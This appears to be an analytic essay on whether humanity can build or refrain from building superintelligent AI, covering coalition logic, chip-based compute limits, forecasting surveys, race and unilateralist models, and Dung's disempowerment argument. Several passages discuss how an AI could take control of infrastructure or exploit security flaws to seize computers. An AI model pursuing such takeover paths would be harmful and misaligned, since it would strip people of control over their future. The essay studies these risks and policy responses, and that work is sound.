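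Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, turned this idea into a logic for reasoning about groups. With *G* again standing for the coalition, [*G*]φ means that *G* can force the statement φ to be true. Two of the usual rules are useful here:

- If *G* is part of a larger coalition *H*, then [*G*]φ implies [*H*]φ. The members of *G* can follow the same plan as before, and it works whatever the newcomers do.
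- [*G*]φ implies ¬[*R*]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". If *G* could force φ and the rest could force its opposite, both could carry out their plans, and φ would have to be true and false at once.

A coalition that cannot force a result may still be able to prevent it. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) therefore distinguishes between coalitions that can force both a result and its absence, only the result, only its absence, or neither. France and Belgium could block a new act but not force one. Luxembourg alone could do neither, a position Wang calls "full inability".

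### Two developers and a supplier

Suppose that two developers, A and B, need chips from a supplier, C. The technology will exist if C supplies chips and at least one developer builds it. Let *b* stand for "the technology exists". Then three coalitions can force building:

[A, C]*b*, [B, C]*b* and [A, B, C]*b*.

C alone can prevent the technology by refusing to supply, and A and B can prevent it together by refusing to build:

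[C]¬*b* and [A, B]¬*b*.

By the rule about larger coalitions, so can A with C, B with C, and all three.

Now suppose chips become freely available. Then either developer can build the technology alone, only the two together can prevent it, and C no longer affects the outcome.

| Coalition | Can force, while C controls the chips | Can force, once chips are freely available |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | Neither | Building only |
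| C alone | Absence only | Neither |
| A and B | Absence only | Either |
| A and C, or B and C | Either | Building only |
| All three | Either | Either |

A previously could not settle anything alone but can now build the technology without help, even though A has learned nothing and hired nobody. A and C together can no longer prevent it, because B can build it without them.

In both situations, all three actors together can force either result, so "humanity can build it" and "humanity can refrain from building it" are both true. They don't contradict each other, just as "she can sit" and "she can stand" don't. But neither tells us much, because a coalition that includes everybody can force whatever some combination of actions would produce. It is more useful to know which smaller coalitions would be enough. While C controls the chips, one refusal prevents the technology. If chips were freely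 available and there were twenty developers, any one of them could build it, and all twenty would have to hold back to prevent it.

The example assumes that anyone with chips is certain to succeed. If A's project had only a 60% chance of working and B stayed out, A and C could give the technology a 60% chance of existing but could not guarantee it. They could still prevent it just as reliably, because a developer without chips is certain to fail. Technical uncertainty therefore weakens the claim that a group can build a technology more than the claim that it can refrain from building it.

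Coalition logic also assumes that the members can settle on a joint plan. In Stemplowska's case of the thousand buttons, the two people in separate rooms count as a coalition that can force a match because many plans would produce one, but they have no way to agree on which plan to follow. If A and B are rivals in hostile countries, they can still prevent the technology together, as the table shows, but reaching and keeping an agreement may be the hardest part.

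### Aguirre's claim that humanity can refrain

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity can "decide not to build our replacement". By "our replacement" he means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, and especially superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The only known way to make powerful general AI is through enormous computations, which are so difficult and expensive that not doing them is, in a sense, easy. But no company or country wants to stop alone, so governments would have to stop the companies and then make agreements to stop one another. Aguirre thinks that, at a minimum, the United States and China must each decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, and then join other countries in an agreement that inspectors can verify.

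This plan relies on suppliers in the same position as C. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies such as NVIDIA design them. Governments would limit the computation behind any AI model's output, at first to 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. The chips could help enforce the limits. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message quickly, because no signal travels faster than light. It could also stop working unless somebody kept renewing its licence.

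Aguirre suggests that several parties could share control of the licences, which would mean designing the coalitions deliberately. If renewing a licence required signatures from four of five governments, any four could keep a chip running, and any two could shut it down by refusing to sign.

When the claim is that humanity can refrain from building a technology, the resistance comes from the people who want to build it. Without resistance, the claim is trivially true, because there won't be any superhuman AI if nobody does anything that would lead to it. If prevention has to work against everything that every developer might do, the claim is extremely demanding. Aguirre's version falls between these extremes and is informative, because he names the governments and firms that would have to cooperate. If they did, other developers would find it very hard to get new chips. Chips that developers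 already own are a bigger problem, since a supplier can't take them back. Aguirre replies that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of the controls.

The proposal also meets Stemplowska's conditions much better than universal nose-touching does. Governments have ways of making decisions, and a law would tell each chip company what to do. Aguirre says the main thing missing is political and social will. That lack makes governments less likely to act, but whether they would succeed if they did act is a separate question.

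He also distinguishes choosing not to build something from being prevented by others. It is probably possible to create cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, but Aguirre says armies have chosen not to. He thinks attempts to prevent major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record. In the chip example, A and B exercise restraint if they agree not to build, while C prevents them from building if it refuses to supply the chips. Aguirre begins with decisions in Washington and Beijing because restraint needs the consent of those who could build the technology.

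Refraining is harder than building in one respect. The builders of a fusion plant need to succeed only once before 2045, but a coalition that wants no superintelligence before 2100 has to succeed every year until then. Aguirre admits that his limits would weaken over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, they would need about 98 times less computation after five years. Governments would then have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ operations to about 10²⁵ to exclude the same systems.

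The same study found that the cost of a given level of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year. If both trends continued, a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years. Far more developers could then afford one, and the situation would start to resemble the second column of the table. Aguirre accepts that limits on computation might eventually become irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate systems according to their risks or abilities.

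The suppliers' position may also change. ORF Middle East, a research institute, cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype of an advanced chip-etching machine, though not yet a commercially viable one. If China succeeds, ASML could no longer block new chips by itself. But this would weaken an export ban against China more than it would weaken Aguirre's plan. China would be a party to his agreement, so its government could also stop its own manufacturers from supplying the machines.

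*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Restricting research could slow the improvements that make a limit on computation less effective over time. But research has no equivalent of ASML. Anyone with a good idea and a modest number of chips can contribute, so more people would have to comply.

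Aguirre's claim also depends on which AI he means. He thinks a hard cap would probably prevent runaway superintelligence but is unlikely to prevent AI at the level of human experts unless it is quite low. Dung believes that many systems well short of superintelligence could disempower humanity. If Dung is right, Aguirre's coalition could prevent superintelligence and still fail to prevent the AI in Dung's first premise.

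### Could the German army have overthrown Hitler?

People who resist an attempt can make it fail, or they can let it succeed and then punish those who made it. Both kinds of resistance matter in Lawford-Smith's discussion of whether the German military could have overthrown Hitler. The army had weapons, training and better access to him than almost any other group. But on her account a group's ability depends on what its members can do, and she argues the soldiers could not do their parts. Loyalty to Hitler was fierce, informants were everywhere, and the penalty for treason was probably death. Soldiers had also sworn personal oaths to him, which made it hard for them even to conceive of a plot. She concludes that the army probably lacked the ability to overthrow him.

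Lawford-Smith argues that the soldiers were prevented from plotting "for all practical purposes", and that requiring someone to have physically stopped them would be too strict a test. A soldier who began to plan would soon confide in an informant and die for it. Similarly, the furniture removal company in her example would be unable to lift a piano that needed four men if it had only two.

The threat of death, unlike the informants, doesn't make a soldier unable to act, though. Suppose he is entirely willing to die. If he could carry out his part but would face a firing squad the next morning, he would suffer terribly for it, but he is able to do it. If an informant would expose him before he had recruited anyone, the regime has taken away that ability, however brave he is. The two men with the piano are also unable, since they would fail however much they were willing to suffer. Lawford-Smith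 is interested in what groups ought to do, and a near-certain death may well excuse a soldier from trying, but it doesn't follow that he would have failed.

It is also hard to decide whose resistance to hold fixed, because many of the people who would have stopped a plot against Hitler were themselves soldiers. "The army could have overthrown Hitler" is true if no soldier resists, since a coup that every soldier joined would almost certainly have succeeded. It is doubtful if the soldiers' loyalties stay as they were, which made success much less likely. It is false if it means that a handful of conspirators could have forced the result whatever the other soldiers did. Lawford-Smith assesses each soldier's options while holding the others' loyalty fixed. That is reasonable for one soldier, but the loyalty of all the soldiers can't be an outside obstacle to the army.

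The best defence of her conclusion is that willing soldiers had no safe way to find one another. They might all have been ready to act but unable to coordinate, like the people with the thousand buttons. On this view, the informants did more than the executioners to weaken the army's ability to act, because they made it dangerous for soldiers to ask who else was willing.

Some officers did find one another. The historian Danny Orbach dates the conspirators' attempts on Hitler's life from 1938 to July 1944, and says that their ability to kill him depended on their access to bombs and troops. In the last attempt, a bomb exploded in the room where Hitler was holding a meeting, but he survived. So informants would not have stopped every soldier before he could act. But six years of failure don't suggest that any one attempt was likely to work, and killing Hitler would not by itself have given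 the conspirators control of Germany. They seem to have had a small chance, which counts as an ability only on a weak reading of "can".

Aguirre's proposals for AI include both kinds of resistance. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they were not careless, and their leaders could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could still build the AI despite these penalties, and a sufficiently rich or reckless one might. But it couldn't if its chips stopped working without a licence, unless it found other chips. Liability would do little to restrain a government that wanted to build such AI, so the plan has to rely on the international agreement and control of the chips to restrain states.

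## Putting a date and a probability on the claim

The claim "by 2100, humanity is capable of building X" is ambiguous even when the speaker has said how much effort and resistance to assume. It can mean that X would exist by 2100 if people made the effort (the completion reading), or that humanity will be in a position to build X by 2100, even if finishing it would take several more years (the readiness reading).

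Suppose the makers of the fifty-year washing machine start work in 2027. They find a lasting rubber in 2038, then need four years to build a factory that can use it, and sell the first machine in 2042. The claim that humanity can build the machine by 2040 is true on the readiness reading, because people know everything they need to know by then. It is false on the completion reading, because even with the effort we assumed, there is no machine until 2042.

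Suppose instead that the research would take eight years and the factory four, but nobody ever starts. The claim is true on the completion reading, because starting in 2027 would have produced a machine by 2039. But in 2040 anyone who wanted a machine would still have to wait twelve years. Whether humanity counts as ready depends on how long a wait we allow. It isn't ready in 2040 if the limit is five years, but if there is no limit, it was ready in 2027, and perhaps the medieval monks were ready too.

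Dung's definition fits the completion reading, but some of his reasons fit the readiness reading better. For instance, he argues that cheaper hardware might eventually make very capable AI possible even if people stopped doing AI research. The difference matters for his second premise, that someone will build such AI by 2100 if humanity can. If humanity became ready only in 2098 and the work took five years, nobody would finish by 2100, however strong the incentives were.

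Carlsmith's first premise is about readiness, because it says that building certain systems will *become* possible and financially feasible by 2070. Grace and colleagues' survey also defines a feasible task in terms of readiness. The definition ignores whether a laboratory would choose to do the work, but only for the final year of that work. A respondent who expected a worldwide ban on AI research in 2030 would therefore give a later date, because the ban would delay the earlier research. Dung's claim, by contrast, assumes little effort to stop the research.

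### The probability given the effort

The clearest way to state a capability claim is as a conditional probability:

P(X exists by T | E, R, B),

where E is the building effort from now on, R is the resistance and B is whatever else we hold fixed. For the washing machine, the engineer's figure was 60%.

The condition needs care, because companies usually keep paying for work that is going well. Suppose early tests of new rubbers go well half the time. When they do, the makers continue, and 90% of those programmes succeed. When the tests go badly, the makers give up, although 30% of those programmes would have succeeded if they had continued. If the makers always continued, the chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Among the programmes they actually continue, it is 90%.

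The 60% is the chance that humanity can build the machine, because it is calculated as if the effort continues whatever the early results. The chance that the machine will exist is the 50% chance that the makers continue multiplied by the 90% chance that they succeed if they do, which gives 45%. Multiplying by 60% instead would give 30%, which is too low. The two methods agree only when the effort doesn't depend on how the work is going. In AI it probably does, since investors are more willing to pay for larger models when the previous ones have impressed them.

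Forecasters sometimes make their predictions conditional on a result being achieved, rather than on an effort being made. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In one question, they asked participants to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to give the probability that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Someone who thinks the milestone very unlikely can still answer, and anyone who disagrees with the answer knows that the dispute is about what would happen after the milestone.

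### War and other disruptions

Dung concedes that an all-out nuclear war might halt or reverse technological progress, and that humanity would then be unable to build more powerful AI. He asks readers to lower their confidence in his first premise according to how likely they think such a disruption is. In a note, he says that readers with no clear view can instead treat the whole argument, including its conclusion, as conditional on no such disruption occurring.

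These options give different numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI would exist by 2100 given the effort and no disruption, and a 10% chance that a war would end progress first. Allowing for the risk of war, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Either figure is legitimate, but someone who uses 80% has to state the condition in the conclusion. Otherwise the conclusion will sound like a forecast for the actual world, even though it leaves out the possibility of war.

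For a claim about ability, it seems better to assume there will be no war. We say that a tennis player can win a match tomorrow without subtracting the chance of an earthquake. We can also reasonably hold fixed the things that nobody does for the sake of the technology, such as ordinary economic growth. But we shouldn't hold fixed what the effort to build it would change. For example, a large programme trains new chemists, and an AI company can use its current models to help build the next ones.

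"No disruption" should still allow for things going wrong. If chemists discover that no rubber lasts fifty years, that is a result of the research, and assuming it away would make the claim trivial. Damage caused by AI is harder to classify. Dung considers an AI that tries to disempower humanity before it is able to, and does so much harm that people stop further development. If people respond with a ban, the ban is prevention effort. If the harm wrecks the world's chip factories, that is a disruption, but the building effort caused it, so it should probably stay in the calculation.

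### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues included a condition of this kind in their question about every task, telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They left it out of their question about every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

Expectations of disruption could explain part of this gap but probably not most of it. Suppose respondents thought that if science continued undisturbed, there was an 80% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2116. Their overall estimate would fall to 50% only if they also thought there was nearly a 40% chance that a disruption would end progress first.

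The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. (The largest group of answers named computer and mathematical jobs, which looks odd now that coding and mathematics are among the things AI does best.)

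Even the form of the answer made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would reach a given probability, and the rest gave its probability by a given year. On the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The 2047 figure gives the two methods equal weight.

The method of combining answers also assumes that every respondent is certain machines will eventually do every task. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, and then averaged the curves. Every such curve approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task. This matters little for a date in the 2040s but more for one near 2100.

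A fourth round of the survey appeared in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisation AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed those of 1,580 researchers.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
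| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier, and the gap between them has narrowed but is still more than half a century. One date puts full automation comfortably before Dung's deadline and the other only just before it, so each should be quoted with the question it answers. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and only about 10% of those invited had replied. The survey team thinks the sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it was drawn from.

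One of the 2023 forecasts already looks much too late. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050. AI was solving them by November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. An early success doesn't refute a 50% forecast, but it is a reason to suspect that respondents underestimated progress in work where a computer can check the answer.

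In a more recent but much smaller survey, in October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers directly whether AI of this kind is possible at all. The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that only 3.9% said nobody could build it, while 22.3% said it already existed. The researchers' answers must partly reflect different ideas of what counts as AGI.

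### Carlsmith's numbers

In 2021, Carlsmith gave his first premise a probability of 65%. Assuming it was true, he gave 80% to his second, about the incentives to build and deploy AI systems that can plan. The probability of both is therefore 52%. With four further premises about misalignment and its effects, he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

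Separating the two premises makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks that companies will prefer narrow tools that don't plan can lower the 80% without changing the 65%. But the first premise also depends partly on the incentives covered by the second, because what is "financially feasible" depends on how much buyers will pay. Dung notes that Carlsmith supports the first premise mostly with indirect evidence such as surveys, so the problems of wording affect it too.

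### Dung's evidence, two years later

Dung relied mainly on scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the scale increases. With enough data and a large enough model, the relation to computing power is roughly

error ∝ C^(−a),

where C is the computing power used in training and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%. That sounds modest, but Dung pointed out that performance on almost every interesting test had also improved greatly with scale, and that nobody had identified an important ability that did not. He thought it would be quite a coincidence if the improvement stopped just short of human level.

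He combined this with a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available to train the largest models would grow about ten billion times between 2025 and 2100, or about 36% a year, as computing got cheaper and companies spent more. By the formula above, this growth would reduce the prediction error by about two thirds. We can't tell from the formula what a model with so small an error would be able to do, and Dung called his argument tentative. He added that even if scaling fell short, researchers would have until 2100 to find something else, which is longer than the field has existed.

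By late 2026 there is better evidence for his premise, though not all of it is about scaling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes their main public measurement, which is that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

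METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's best guess was that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Dung had mentioned this possibility but did not base his argument on it. So his premise looks stronger than in 2024, while the claim that scale alone is enough remains open. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

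Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model in the data, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he finds that the scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies, according to 80,000 Hours, that the scores were not METR's main evidence, just the part Anthropic did not redact. The dispute matters less than it may seem for a deadline of 2100, because work that would have taken 30 years at the old pace would take about 21 years at Ord's figure and 15 at METR's.

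Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding that on real tasks inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks implied that models could handle tasks more than thirty times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable figure, but for a lower success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though people remained central to the work.

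Naam's figures are a serious objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, but a weak one to a claim about 2100. Suppose the 16 minutes doubled only once every two years. By the early 2050s, AI systems would then succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a full working year. To cast doubt on Dung's premise, a critic needs a reason to think that progress will stop, or that AI systems will not improve in this way at some necessary kind of work.

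The best candidate is work that needs judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, is easy to apply when a computer can check the answer but hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. It is therefore risky to extend trends from coding to everything else, but this doesn't show that researchers will fail to solve the problem within seventy years.

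### Evidence about disempowerment

Dung's premise requires more than AI that is good at research. The AI would also have to succeed if it tried to take permanent control of humanity's future while people resisted. Nobody can safely test this, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Faster research is not the same as that power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Low risk doesn't prove a lack of power, since a model might be able to do harm and never try. Still, METR could accept that research was speeding up without concluding that the models were already a catastrophic danger.

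Dung argues for this part of the premise largely by analogy. Humans came to dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so an AI sufficiently superior to humans in areas such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion could probably dominate us. It could also work without rest and run as thousands or millions of copies. But AI depends on infrastructure that people run, such as power stations, and humans never depended on chimpanzees in this way. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to replace those people or keep them working. Dung answers that people will voluntarily hand over control of infrastructure because doing so is useful. That seems likely for some systems, but how much people hand over depends on their choices as well as on the AI's abilities.

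Some test results are more directly relevant. According to 80,000 Hours, Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Hacking is one of the areas on Dung's list, and such flaws could help an AI seize computers. Keeping control of those computers while engineers tried to disconnect them would probably be much harder.

Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing that AI might seize vast power is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered. This matters more for Dung's conclusion than for his first premise. In Dung's sense, an AI is capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed if it tried, so an AI that gained vast power might have this capability and still leave humanity in charge of its own future.

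Surveys about outcomes can't replace an estimate of this capability either. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. That figure depends on whether people can build such AI, whether they will, and what it would then do. A researcher who answered 10% might be nearly certain that humanity can build it but expect companies to make it safe.

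It therefore helps to split the probability of Dung's first premise in two. Suppose that spending on AI never exceeds 1% of world output a year, nobody tries to stop the work and no war ends progress. A reader might then give a 90% chance that AI better than human experts at nearly all intellectual work would exist by 2100, and a 60% chance that such AI, if it existed, could permanently disempower humanity. The product is 54%, which is slightly too low an estimate for the premise if less capable AI could also disempower humanity, as Dung believes. These figures are only an illustration, but the research results of 2026 are mostly a reason to raise the 90%, while raising the 60% would require evidence about how AI systems fare against people trying to stop them.

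## Judging whether what humanity can build will be built

Someone who gives Dung's first premise a 54% probability thinks it slightly more likely than not that the AI would exist by 2100 if key actors worked hard on it and did little to stop it. She has not yet estimated how likely they are to behave that way. Dung's second premise is that they will, so if humanity can build such AI by 2100, someone will.

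Dung gives two reasons. The first is incentives. AI that could do most human tasks would be worth almost unlimited money, and states expect a military advantage from it. The companies and governments that have already spent enormous sums also want the work to continue. The second is that a growing number of actors could do it. Once one laboratory can build such AI, Dung expects others to follow, because new algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing gets cheaper. If small groups of citizens could eventually build it too, he doubts that even strict surveillance would stop every group that is reckless, malevolent or ignorant.

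Incentives make each actor likely to build, and when there are many actors, somebody is likely to build even if most are cautious. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six months to a year. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), expects most companies to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both may be right, since staying at the frontier can become more expensive while matching an older model becomes cheaper. The falling cost of matching older models is more relevant to Dung's premise, which concerns a fixed level of ability.

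### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) proposes a much broader claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

He reasons that funders' priorities affect when people obtain a capability but not whether they do. People may reach a neglected technology by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make it easy enough to build with very little effort. Suppose no appliance maker ever wants to sell a washing machine that lasts fifty years. Chemists working on aircraft might still discover the rubber for its door seal, and a few enthusiasts could then build the machine in a workshop.

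Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might continue doing research but never develop a technology they could have developed. A critic of Dung's second premise expects exactly this to happen with dangerous AI, so the conjecture can't serve as independent evidence against that critic. Its contribution here is Bostrom's explanation of why such neglect tends not to last.

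The conjecture also has no deadline, and would be true if people obtained the capability in 2500. Its condition concerns research in general, so a worldwide ban on AI research would not be enough to make the condition false. Physicists and chip designers would carry on, and on Bostrom's reasoning their work would gradually make the banned technology easier to build. And the conjecture concerns capabilities, not particular devices. People might get the cures and cheap labour that they want from advanced AI by using many narrow tools, none of which could take control of anything. (If the power to disempower humanity is itself an important basic capability, the conjecture covers that as well.)

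Some writers go further and call the outcome inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this view to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines. They consider Bostrom's view more modest because he treats it as likely, rather than certain, that technology will transform humanity. They also argue that belief in inevitability reinforces itself, since anyone sure that somebody will build the technology has a reason to build it first.

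Amodei expressed such a belief in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If investors and ministers agree, they will spend more on building it and less on preventing it. Their confidence would then help to make Dung's premise true, but it would be poor evidence that nobody could have acted otherwise.

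### Races and assurance problems

Whether one developer's restraint is pointless depends on what the others want. Suppose developers A and B can each build a technology or hold back. In the tables below, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

In a race, each developer prefers to build whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
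| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise from B to hold back doesn't help, because A would rather build even if A were certain that B would keep the promise. A government penalty of 2 for building would help, because each developer would then do better by holding back.

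In an assurance problem, each would hold back if it could be sure of the other:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on how much A trusts B. If *q* is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from building, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. With two developers, that much trust may be easy to achieve. But suppose A has twenty rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, and A gets the payoffs in the right-hand column if even one of them builds. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so A should build even though each rival is very likely to hold back.

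According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the critic's blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog dismissed the pledge, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. A company that sincerely makes such a pledge is treating AI as an assurance problem. Amodei's later proposals are meant to raise *q*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI company with roughly an employee's access, so that each company could check that the others were keeping their commitments. If the companies are really in a race, these checks will achieve little without penalties.

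*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race in more detail. Each of *n* teams has a skill that varies randomly between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus *s*, because caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, and a disaster at 0.

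Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's skill and that all choose the same *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Each race it wins instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *sed*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

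*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

The model's main result is that extra teams and extra enmity can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information. If the teams in the same example can all see one another's skill, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. (This is information about skill. Amodei's evaluators would also report on how careful each company was being, which the model doesn't let rivals observe before they choose.)

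The model assumes that every team tries to build AI, so it can't show that somebody will build it. It bears more directly on Dung's third premise, that someone will build a misaligned version. It also helps explain why a developer that slows down alone may achieve little, since that developer is more likely to lose to a less careful team, which then builds the AI.

### When one builder is enough

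The number of actors matters even when all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but misjudge it in different ways. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

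The chance that somebody builds follows the same rule as the crowd of bad darts players. With *N* independent actors, each building with probability *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five actors each have an independent 0.1 probability of building a technology, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 41%. With twenty equally cautious actors, it is 88%. This argument is the strongest support for Dung's second premise, because it holds even if nearly everyone behaves well.

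The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can spoil a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that every signatory must ratify. If twenty states must all ratify a ban, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the ban fails is also 88%. But a technology that needed parts from twenty reluctant suppliers would be just as easy to block, so having more actors makes a technology more likely to be built only where one actor can build it without the rest.

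As with the hundred laboratories looking for a door seal, these figures depend on the actors deciding independently. But actors read the same research, hear about the same accidents and may live under the same laws. Suppose that the twenty actors are equally likely to be all cautious, in which case each builds with probability 0.02, or all reckless, in which case each builds with probability 0.18. Each actor's overall probability of building is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one builds falls from 88% to about 66%. If all twenty always made the same choice, it would be 10%. Actors also respond to one another. A state might start building because it thinks a rival has started, or give up because everyone else has.

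They may also take the curse into account. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers researchers who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others have probably seen reasons against it. She should therefore be more reluctant to publish than her own impression suggests. But if everyone always stayed silent for this reason, she could learn nothing from their silence about what they had seen. The post derives a solution in which a researcher with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time.

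Suppose fifteen researchers are each deciding whether to publish a paper that is in fact harmful, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they follow their impressions, the chance that somebody publishes is about 99%. If they reason in this way, each one with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time, and the chance falls to 43%. If they vote and follow the majority, it is about 2%. Careful reasoning is therefore a much weaker protection than a joint decision, and it protects only against honest mistakes, not against a company that expects to profit.

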